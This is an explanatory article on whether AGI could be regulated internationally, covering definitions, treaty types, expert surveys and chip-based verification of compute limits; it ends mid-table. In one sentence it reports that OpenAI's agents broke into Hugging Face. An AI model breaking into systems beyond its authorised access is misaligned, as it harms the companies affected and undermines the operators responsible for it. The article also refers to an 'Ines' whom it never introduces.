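# Could AGI be regulated internationally? What lab leaders, academics and policymakers think

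## What regulating AGI internationally would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Regulating it internationally would mean that states agree to binding rules on how they and their companies develop or use such systems. As of November 2026, no agreement between states limits how capable AI systems may be, and experts disagree about whether one is possible, likely or desirable. Some of this disagreement arises because people use "an AI treaty" to mean different things, from a hotline between governments to a worldwide ban.

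### AGI, superintelligence and "SI"

People disagree about how a system must compare with humans to count as AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several others, in his case partly because it leaves out physical skills such as moving about. OpenAI has a more demanding definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". Both OpenAI quotations appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the record of a roundtable in the US Capitol where speakers offered three more definitions. One of these was a system able to "automate the process of automation", meaning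 speed up AI research itself. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a measurable definition, in which an AGI must match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult on the tests that psychologists give people.

The definitions still overlap a good deal. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a definition from each contributor. Most describe a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at human level or better, with some autonomy.

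The remaining differences between definitions matter for a treaty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult standard to systems that researchers evaluated in 2024 and 2025. The systems fail because the standard requires parity across all the abilities it covers, and they combined wide knowledge with poor long-term memory. The same systems might pass under a looser definition. If a rule took effect "when AGI arrives", its signatories could therefore argue for years over whether it applied. Drafters can avoid this by tying the rule to something measurable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction through AI. Their limits apply to compute,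 the computing power used to train a model.

Scher and colleagues intend their treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. They expect AGI to come first, and they would halt development before AGI can automate AI research because they fear that superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. Many proposals to regulate AGI are likewise mainly about the superintelligence that might come after it.

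Since September 2026, "superintelligence" in US government documents can mean any artificial intelligence, however capable. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that American government documents should use "superintelligence", as MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* (2026). A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's full text, published in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026), sets no threshold of capability and defines SI as whatever existing US law already calls artificial intelligence. That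 definition would seem to include a film recommendation service, since a lawyers' note on Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), describes the law as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people.

The confusion over the word "superintelligence" can mislead readers about policy. According to MeriTalk, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He was refusing global control of AI altogether, but anyone who took the word in its older sense would think he had refused it only for machines cleverer than any human. Both senses can appear in one article. In a late November 2026 report from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, "SI" stands for the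 software that armies use in making decisions. A few paragraphs later, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, calls for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", meaning machines cleverer than any human.

Kratsios had until late November to propose a new legal definition, but the order leaves open whether the public will see it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Few people outside the president's circle have adopted the term, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*. When US officials use it, it is safest to assume they mean "AI".

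### Five arrangements, from weakest to strongest

States could cooperate on AI in ways that cost them almost nothing or in ways that cost them a great deal.

| Arrangement | What it would require of a state |
|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Nominate scientists, supply them with evidence, and tolerate joint findings that the government may dislike |
| Exchange of information | Warn other governments of serious incidents, share methods, and keep someone at the other end of the line |
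| Common testing standards | Make companies test their models by an agreed method, and maintain a body able to judge the results |
| Binding limits with verification | Cap what companies and the state's own agencies may train, and let outsiders check |
| Prohibition | Give up building the technology until agreed conditions hold, and help to stop everyone else from building it |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the familiar model for a shared assessment. It reports what scientists know, and each government is free to ignore it. Exchanging information requires governments to be a little more open. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange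 would become a common standard if each government had to make its own companies run the tests.

A state gives up much more under binding limits, because it has to open itself to inspection. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how far verification, the checking that other parties keep the agreement, could go. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, and at first inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The state would also have to forbid its scientists certain lines of research. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese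 model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the cap, so repeating that training run would be banned. They concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement and that verification could expose sensitive information.

Their draft both sets limits and imposes a prohibition, which shows that the strictest options on the scale overlap. Looser limits are possible. A cap that rose every year would amount to pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. A prohibition, however, needs every country to take part. If the cautious countries stop and one other carries on, the cautious ones have given up the technology for little gain in safety. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to join, and they provide for sanctions and, as a last resort, for disrupting the projects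 of those that stay out.

### Two hard cases

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which would not limit either country's AI. The plan also lacks verification and enforcement, as an article in War on the Rocks (2026), a security policy magazine, points out. The article classes the hotline as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so lowers the risk that they escalate by mistake. Arms control, by contrast, restricts what states may possess or do, and normally includes ways to detect and respond to violations.

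The Cold War had many examples of both. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. It didn't require either side to give up any warheads. But voluntary steps are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

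A hotline is cooperation on AI and belongs under exchange of information in the table, but it isn't international regulation as defined above. It could become regulation if both governments bound themselves to make their companies report every serious incident within, say, two days. That would be a binding rule on companies, though a modest one. Nobody has announced such a rule. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the September summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, as ending without a formal AI agreement, even though US officials had announced plans for the incident line beforehand.

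The other hard case is the opposite, a binding law that only one state has agreed to. Suppose a country passes a law that any company, domestic or foreign, must obey to sell AI there. The law has penalties, and engineers on another continent may change their product because of it, but it is still national regulation with effects abroad. A foreign company can leave the market or sell a weaker model there. The law also doesn't cover what the company trains and uses only at home, which may include some of the most capable systems. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example, though a slightly awkward one because 27 states made it together. It is international regulation among those states, but a foreign law for an American or Chinese developer.

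### Four questions that the debate runs together

"Is an AI treaty realistic?" can mean at least three things, and a fourth question often hides behind it.

1. Would an agreement work if states wanted it? This is technical feasibility, and it turns largely on verification.
2. Could states come to want it, and keep to it? This is political feasibility.
3. Is it likely? A thing can be possible and still improbable, and the answer needs a date.
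4. Is it desirable? An agreement could work, and be coming, and still be a mistake.

Someone can think an international AI treaty is feasible and desirable but still unlikely. Imagine a retired weapons inspector who spent her career counting missiles. She thinks inspectors could count AI chips as well, and that a bad enough accident might frighten two rival governments into wanting limits. She thinks they should agree to limits immediately, but that they probably won't in the next ten years. One newspaper could accurately report that she backs an AI treaty, and another that she doesn't expect one.

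Scher and colleagues hold a view close to Ines's. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect now, though they warn that better algorithms could weaken it. They write that the political will does not yet exist, but they think the agreement is worth pursuing and expect governments to sign once they understand the risks better.

People who answer "no" can disagree just as much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI because civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so monitors would have to pry into a state's economic and military secrets. They still want governance, and propose that leading states and companies enforce standards that keep military systems recognisable. Kratsios, by contrast, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured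 by a global regulator", an objection that even a perfect inspection method would not address.

The answers affect one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats political will as a separate barrier from technical ones, such as training spread over many sites, but also says that good verification could itself prompt an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly argues that states may agree much more readily to rules if they can check compliance. On this view, some of the political reluctance comes from doubt that compliance can be checked, and better inspection would reduce it, though nobody can yet say by how much.

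### Who counts as an expert

No profession covers all four questions, and nearly everyone who speaks on them has something at stake.

The heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, see new capabilities before anyone else and know what they cost to build, but the rules would also bind them. A strict cap would cut into their business, while a rule that burdens smaller rivals more might help it. Economists use the term regulatory capture when regulated companies shape rules to their own advantage. Company heads' speeches can usefully be checked against what their companies tell investors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, named "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. That carries some weight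 because investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out, though for the same reason lawyers like to list every risk they can think of. Company heads also have reason to please governments. Elon Musk, for example, took up the term "super intelligence" in Trump's presence, according to the same article.

AI scientists can judge whether a limit on compute would hold back capabilities or whether better algorithms would soon make it pointless. They know no more than other well-informed people about which agreements Beijing would sign. Many work for AI companies or depend on them for funding and computing power. Others belong to organisations with a settled view. Scher and colleagues, for example, openly regard preventing superintelligence until the catastrophic risks are under control as the only acceptable course. These ties and views don't justify dismissing the scientists' technical estimates,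 but they are a reason to seek confirmation from someone who would be content with a different answer.

Scholars of international relations and law know how rivals have bargained before and why they have cheated. Their evidence comes from missiles, warships and chemical plants, and how far it applies to software is disputed. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are prominent funders of work on the dangers of AI, and both donated to the RAND programme behind the 2025 collection. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings, and the papers were broadly sceptical of traditional arms control, a result that a donor seeking a treaty would be unlikely to want. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same dangers, paid for the Capitol roundtable. That meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not who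 said it, so readers cannot match the opinions in its record to the interests of the roughly 80 people in the room.

Officials know what their government would accept, and some see intelligence that no academic will. But while in office they also speak for their government, so when one says "never", it may be a forecast or an opening position in a negotiation. When Bessent told an audience in New York that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", he was both describing the situation and setting out a position a week before a summit.

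Legislators are the best judges of what could pass, which matters because in the United States a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. They answer to voters, and a Quinnipiac University poll in 2026 found that 71% of Americans favoured stricter guardrails on AI, so calling for tough rules carries little electoral risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, have proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegal work on nuclear weapons, but it would bind only people under American law.

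## What surveys of experts have found

No one appears to have published a survey asking experts whether a binding agreement on AGI would work if states wanted one. Pollsters and researchers have instead asked how coherent the world's AI rules will be by a certain year, how effective a proposed institution would be, who should regulate AI, and what companies ought to do. The answers are easy to mistake for judgments about whether an agreement is feasible, so the wording of each question matters as much as the percentages. The most useful data come from 2026. Three projects from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, since their respondents answered in the year GPT-4 came out.

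### How likely experts think an agreement is

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran the survey that came closest to directly answering whether AGI could be regulated internationally. Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, it asked foreign policy experts what AI and its rules would look like in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section.

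More than 80% of respondents expected fragmented governance. They answered by moving a slider between a world where all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms and one where each runs its own competing framework. On the published scale, where 100 means full coherence, the average answer was 32 and the median 29.

The scores show how much international regulation each expert expected, not how likely they thought a treaty was. An expert who chose 29 might have expected the United States and China to agree on limits for the most capable models while every country kept its own rules for everything else. Few of these experts expected anything like common, enforced rules among all the major powers within nine years.

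In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR also asked how likely it was that a multilateral treaty with binding obligations on frontier AI would be in force by 2035. Respondents could choose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". To count, the treaty had to include verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". CFR compared this to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

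This is the best-worded question in any of the surveys described here, because it names a date and describes what would count. But it doesn't require the United States or China to join, so a treaty among thirty countries with no frontier developers would qualify. So would a treaty that set no caps and only required companies to report incidents, as long as inspectors could check the reports. Brandt and Segal's text gives no figures for the answers.

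CFR also asked who would most likely have driven a binding framework if one emerged. The largest group chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, ahead of options such as the European Union or a UN-led process. Because the question was conditional, respondents who thought a framework almost impossible could still name a driver. Brandt and Segal call the bilateral route "a dim prospect" in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, but that is their own reading of US–China relations, not a survey result.

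Their shorter article changes the meaning of another result. In it, they write that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". According to the fuller account, respondents judged how various events would affect governance, not which was most likely to trigger change, and more than 70% thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make it more coherent. It is a little surprising that the figure for a treaty wasn't higher, since treaties are meant to set common rules. 43% expected a treaty to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited the number of nuclear powers.

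CFR recruited by emailing its own members and those of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal present the results as expert expectations rather than a representative sample, and they give no response rate. Among the 232 people who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. 73% of respondents rated themselves as strongly familiar with international relations, and 39% with technical developments in AI. Their answers are therefore better evidence about what governments will do than about whether inspectors could monitor a training run.

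### Security officials and forecasters

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another American think tank, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) contains the full findings. Most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). More than half rated the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, at or above the level they would accept.

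None of the results in Mauro's summary concerns an international agreement. At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute urged Washington to start detailed talks with China, but that was his own advice, not a survey result. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the survey found the US government can't verify what frontier developers claim. This bears indirectly on a treaty, because the government would struggle to vouch for its own companies to a rival if it couldn't check their claims.

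Both surveys closed before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and before the US–China summit in September. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the IST report, asks readers to keep in mind how much has happened since. If CFR's respondents were right that a serious accident would push governments towards common rules, a survey taken now might give different results. Nobody can tell from the existing data whether the respondents would consider the break-in serious enough.

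Regular forecasting could in principle pick up such changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects monthly predictions from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a strong record in forecasting. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026 on the arrival of AGI and its effects on people. The next round, covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was more closely related to regulation, as panellists predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction would show that a government was willing to act against a developer, but the government might be acting alone because no treaty existed.

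LEAP also shows how wording can mislead. For one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after critics objected. The two figures can differ widely. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25%. A forecast about a treaty would have the same problem if forecasters had to predict how a panel would later judge whether governance had become "effective".

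### Whether proposed institutions would work

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, has done the most work on AGI specifically. It defines AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems as well as or better than people. In the first phase of this work, in 2023, its steering committee wrote 22 questions and selected 55 experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the EU and Russia. According to the project's report, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), staff interviewed some of the experts, received written replies from others, and used online statements for the rest. Those who replied chose which questions to answer.

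The result is a collection of opinions rather than a poll, so it can't show what share of experts hold any given view. Several questions also assume that there will be an agreement. "What enforcement powers will be needed to make a UN Convention on AGI effective?" is hard to answer for someone who thinks there will never be such a convention. Another question asked whether attempts to govern AGI might be counterproductive, which did leave room for doubters.

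The second phase does have numbers. Between 15 November and 31 December 2023, participants rated five models of global governance by how effective each would be. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) gives these ratings, in which rounding takes some rows past 100%:

| Proposed model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Ratings |
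|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, helped by narrow AI systems that carry out the rules | 51% | 30% | 19% | 179 |
| A UN agency for AGI, with other international bodies handling some functions | 47% | 29% | 25% | 184 |
| Decentralised emergence of AGI that no one owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| A treaty placing the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for members | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
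| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

Only the top-rated model won even a bare majority, with 90 of 179 participants rating it high or very high. The supervised chip centres, which come closest to the binding limits that Scher and colleagues propose, drew the most low ratings. Decentralised AGI, which would involve hardly any regulation, got slightly more high ratings than the centres did.

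A single rating of effectiveness combines objections about desirability, politics and technology. Commenters on the chip centres, for example, complained that the plan would slow economic growth, that governments would have to hand capabilities to a third party, and that anyone with a good gaming computer can build AI. The question was also worded as if the institution existed, so a participant could rate a UN agency as highly effective while being sure that no great power would ever accept it.

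Participants were more enthusiastic when they rated individual features. For example, 57% of them gave a 9 or 10 out of 10 to a requirement to comply with a possible UN convention on AGI. But those questions covered only nonmilitary systems, which leaves out much of what worries rival states. One participant predicted that AGI would probably emerge first from unregulated military research and that a UN agency would therefore be ineffective.

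The project used a Real-Time Delphi, in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. This helps a group think a problem through, but it means the final ratings aren't independent opinions. The Millennium Project's branches and contacts recruited the panel. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. The 338 had already chosen to take part, so this 68% isn't a response rate. Participants included Stuart Russell, a well-known AI scientist at Berkeley, two science fiction authors and someone from a planetarium in Pamplona. The organisers deliberately sought a broad panel, with lawyers, diplomats and philosophers as well as technical people, so it is generous to describe everyone who rated the models as an expert.

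### What professors wanted in 2023

In a 2023 survey of 213 American computer science professors, 22% favoured a global organisation or treaty to regulate AI. The news site Axios, the polling company Generation Lab and Syracuse University ran the survey online between 14 July and 6 August, with respondents from 65 of the country's top 100 computer science programmes. A new federal agency was the most popular choice, at 37%, while 16% chose Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector (Axios, *Exclusive survey*, 2023). *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (Loughlin, 2023), Syracuse's announcement of the results, adds that 14% said AI cannot be regulated and 3% that it should not be.

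These seven shares add up to 99%, which suggests that each professor picked one answer from a list. If so, the 22% counts only those who put a global body first. Professors who wanted both a federal agency and a treaty would have had to choose, so the other 78% didn't necessarily oppose a treaty. The 14% counts professors who doubted that AI could be regulated at all, not everyone who thought a treaty impossible.

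Axios and Generation Lab paraphrased the question in their announcements instead of printing it, so it is hard to know what kind of AI the professors had in mind. It may well not have been AGI. When asked about their concerns, 42% chose discrimination and bias, and 22% chose mass unemployment. A national agency is a natural way to deal with biased hiring software, and professors who chose one for that reason might answer quite differently about superintelligence.

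Generation Lab (2023) calls the sample representative. According to its *AI Expert Survey*, the company compiles scholars' contact details from their universities, invites those who fit the study, and pays an honorarium to those who finish. This is better than letting volunteers sign up, but professors can still ignore the invitation, and neither Axios nor Generation Lab published a response rate. Even a perfectly random sample of 213 would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points either side of the 22%. Axios warned that the professors' expertise was in technology rather than politics.

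The same partners surveyed 216 professors that October. In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), 56% described the heads of AI companies as "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. This finding is about the executives' motives, and a professor who distrusted them could still support regulation.

### Agreement on what companies should do

A 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found almost unanimous agreement among experts, but about what companies should do rather than about international regulation. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports 51 responses from 92 invited experts, a response rate of 55%, collected between 26 April and 8 May. Participants rated 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, from –2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On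 average, 85% agreed with each statement. About 98% agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them.

Respondents did not have to consider whether states could reach an agreement or keep it, so someone could strongly agree with every statement and still think a treaty hopeless. The ratings are weak evidence of where a treaty might meet resistance. Assessing risks before release scored 1.9 and third-party audits 1.8. Registering large training runs with a state authority scored 1.1, notifying a state before release 0.9, and notifying other developers 0.4. Company staff supported notifying states less (0.5) than academics did (1.5), but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance, as the survey included only 13 academics. Schuett and colleagues deliberately did not specify the state authority in the statement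 on registration, and they suspect that this made people hesitate.

The statements were abstract, and the typical respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes. Schuett and colleagues say that more specific wording would probably have reduced agreement, but they regard broad agreement as a useful starting point for standards. They also admit that they probably favoured experts they already knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI developers.

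The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, later had two people assess the survey, and both thought it valuable. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that people already concerned about safety might be over-represented. It adds that people can agree with a practice in principle without facing the trade-offs involved. A treaty with inspections would involve many such trade-offs. The summary *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* reports the other evaluator's concern that the choice of statements was circular, because Schuett and colleagues took some of them from what companies already did and then counted the companies' own staff among those who agreed.

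### Who the surveys leave out

Chinese experts are nearly absent from this evidence, although CFR's respondents thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to binding rules. IST surveyed Americans, and the professors all worked at American universities. The Millennium Project's participants included more than a dozen people from China, one of them at Peking University's Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but the project published ratings of the five models only for the whole panel. A poll of Chinese specialists on this question would be more useful than another survey of American ones, though respondents in Beijing might be reluctant to contradict their government.

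The surveys also reveal little about legislators' views. IST's sample included leaders from the legislative branch, but Mauro's summary doesn't separate their answers from those of generals and officials. No poll asking members of Congress or any other parliament about a binding AGI agreement appears to be public. No one has surveyed the people who ran inspections under earlier treaties, either. Schuett and colleagues recommend that future surveys include experts from the nuclear and aviation industries. Open letters can't fill these gaps, because their signatories select themselves and nobody counts the people who declined to sign.

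To measure feasibility, a survey would have to describe one arrangement in detail, such as a cap on training compute with inspectors in data centres, and specify which countries had to join and by when. Respondents could then judge separately whether the arrangement would work, whether those countries would sign it, and whether they should.

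## Whether compliance with an agreement could be checked

Checking an AI agreement would mostly mean keeping track of chips. A model is a file that anyone can copy, and an algorithm can fit in a researcher's head, but the chips that train a model are expensive physical objects. People who think verification is possible argue in four steps:

1. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips.
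2. A few companies make these chips, and the buyers install them in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity.
3. Governments can therefore count the chips and inspect the buildings.
4. Once they know where the chips are and what they are doing, they can tell whether anyone has exceeded a limit on training.

Aaron Scher makes a version of this argument in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). He is also the lead author of the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote, with Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which estimates how soon each method of checking could be ready. Much of the optimistic evidence therefore comes from a small group of people, some of whom want a treaty, though they also make substantial concessions.

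### From counting chips to limiting training

Advanced training takes a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that a single Nvidia H100 chip would need 32 years to reach their draft's limit of 10^24 operations, while a cluster of 100,000 would need less than three hours. But researchers keep finding better algorithms, and on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by itself, and approaches other than deep learning might need far less hardware. The draft therefore also bans certain research, a step that Scher and colleagues admit would normally be a bad idea. Such a ban is harder to check than a limit on training.

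The supply chain is a good place for inspectors to start because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. The most advanced factories need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more cautious figure of fewer than 20 facilities for cutting-edge chips, which is still few enough to station inspectors at each one.

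Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. There were millions of them by late 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a range that shows how hard the chips would be to count. China is also building its own chip industry, which inspectors in Taiwan would not see. The proposed remedy is to trace chips through sales records, require owners by law to report them, and watch the repair shops and smuggling networks where unrecorded chips turn up.

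Large sites are hard to hide because of their electricity use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, similar to an average American home, and 100,000 of them need around 130 megawatts once the supporting equipment is included. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. But a satellite image doesn't show whether a data centre trains AI or stores bank records, and a military could in principle generate that much power away from the public grid. Scher's estimates of what intelligence agencies could find are judgments rather than test results, and they have changed. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested that a search for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, and recommended tracking the chips instead. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that agencies could probably find sites with 10,000.

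The count becomes less reliable for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher expects most owners to report their chips, since most are companies that obey the law. That is a fair assumption about a bank or a university, but it doesn't help if the government itself is hiding chips. Without outside checks, the US and China would each have to trust that the other's domestic count was honest. The draft would therefore let foreign inspectors accompany the local authorities as they collect the chips.

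Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show what they are used for. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one to answer customers' questions (inference). Most methods for telling these uses apart are less mature than the methods for counting chips.

### How ready the methods are

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of methods. "High" means that they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means that the method needs some innovation, but fewer than 200 experts could probably design it and put it into use in a year.

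| Method | What it involves | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners report which chips they have and where, and update the record after a sale | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection of data centres | Inspectors count the chips and check their identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellites | Analysts look for construction, power lines and heat | High | Under 1 year |
| Human sources | Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
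| Limits on links between chips | Network equipment keeps small groups of chips from training together efficiently | High | 1–2 years |
| Location checks | Servers time a chip's replies to work out roughly where it is | High | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Breaking the casing destroys the chip | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Re-running of training | A verifier repeats samples of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
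| Flexible monitoring hardware | A secure processor beside the chip reports on its work or restricts it | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart describe these times as quick estimates and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments have shown nothing like it so far, so the real times would probably be longer.

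Limiting the speed of connections between chips could prevent large-scale training while still allowing finished models to run. Thousands of chips training a model together must keep exchanging large updates, whereas small groups can run a finished one independently and send little more than text in and out. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups, with cameras to confirm that nobody changes the wiring. They would not need to see any code. But the limits might also rule out legitimate services that handle images or video, and they would stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow connections.

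Re-running parts of a training run would reveal more about it, but would require more trust. The developer keeps a full record of the run, and a verifier repeats short stretches on other machines to see whether the results match. Scher compares this to cryptocurrency, where checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. But the record contains the model and its code, which governments may come to guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. The verifier's machines would therefore have to be in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart think creating one could take one to six years.

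Monitoring built into the hardware could eventually replace many inspectors' visits. In one design, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip in a sealed case and reports what the chip is doing. If someone breaks the seal, the case destroys the chip. Inspectors could fit such cases to existing chips. But each government would worry that the other's engineers had built in a secret way round the controls, and the cases would have to withstand tampering by a state that had the chips in its own buildings. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress towards hardware this secure and still expected it to take two to five years to develop.

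Human sources could reveal violations without any new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A sizeable secret project would need people like these, as well as builders and cooling engineers, and any of them could talk. The draft would protect informants and their families from reprisals and offer them asylum. This would probably work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in California who suspects a violation can call a journalist, but American negotiators would know that an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory would risk far more by speaking out.

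### What the MIRI draft would limit and inspect

Scher and colleagues chose their limits on clusters and on training to fit together. The largest cluster that could stay unregistered has 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total power. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format (FP16) and about twice as many in a less precise one (FP8). If a training run uses FP8 and reaches half the maximum speed, each chip performs about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. The time needed to reach the limit is then:

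16 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.32 × 10^7 seconds, or about 731 days

So the owner would have to run the 16-chip cluster without a break for two years, or four in FP16. When Scher gave his talk in August 2025, the draft set the chip threshold at eight H100s, which would also double the time, and the published version says the threshold may have to return to eight. The same 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the point at which a training run must be reported.

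By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Many of these were free to download, so no treaty could recall them. The draft instead caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations, a stricter limit than the one for new models. An unregistered cluster would reach that cap in 73 days, which makes this rule much easier to break unnoticed than the ban on large new models.

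Governments would register the largest clusters first. The deadlines follow the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the training limit:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
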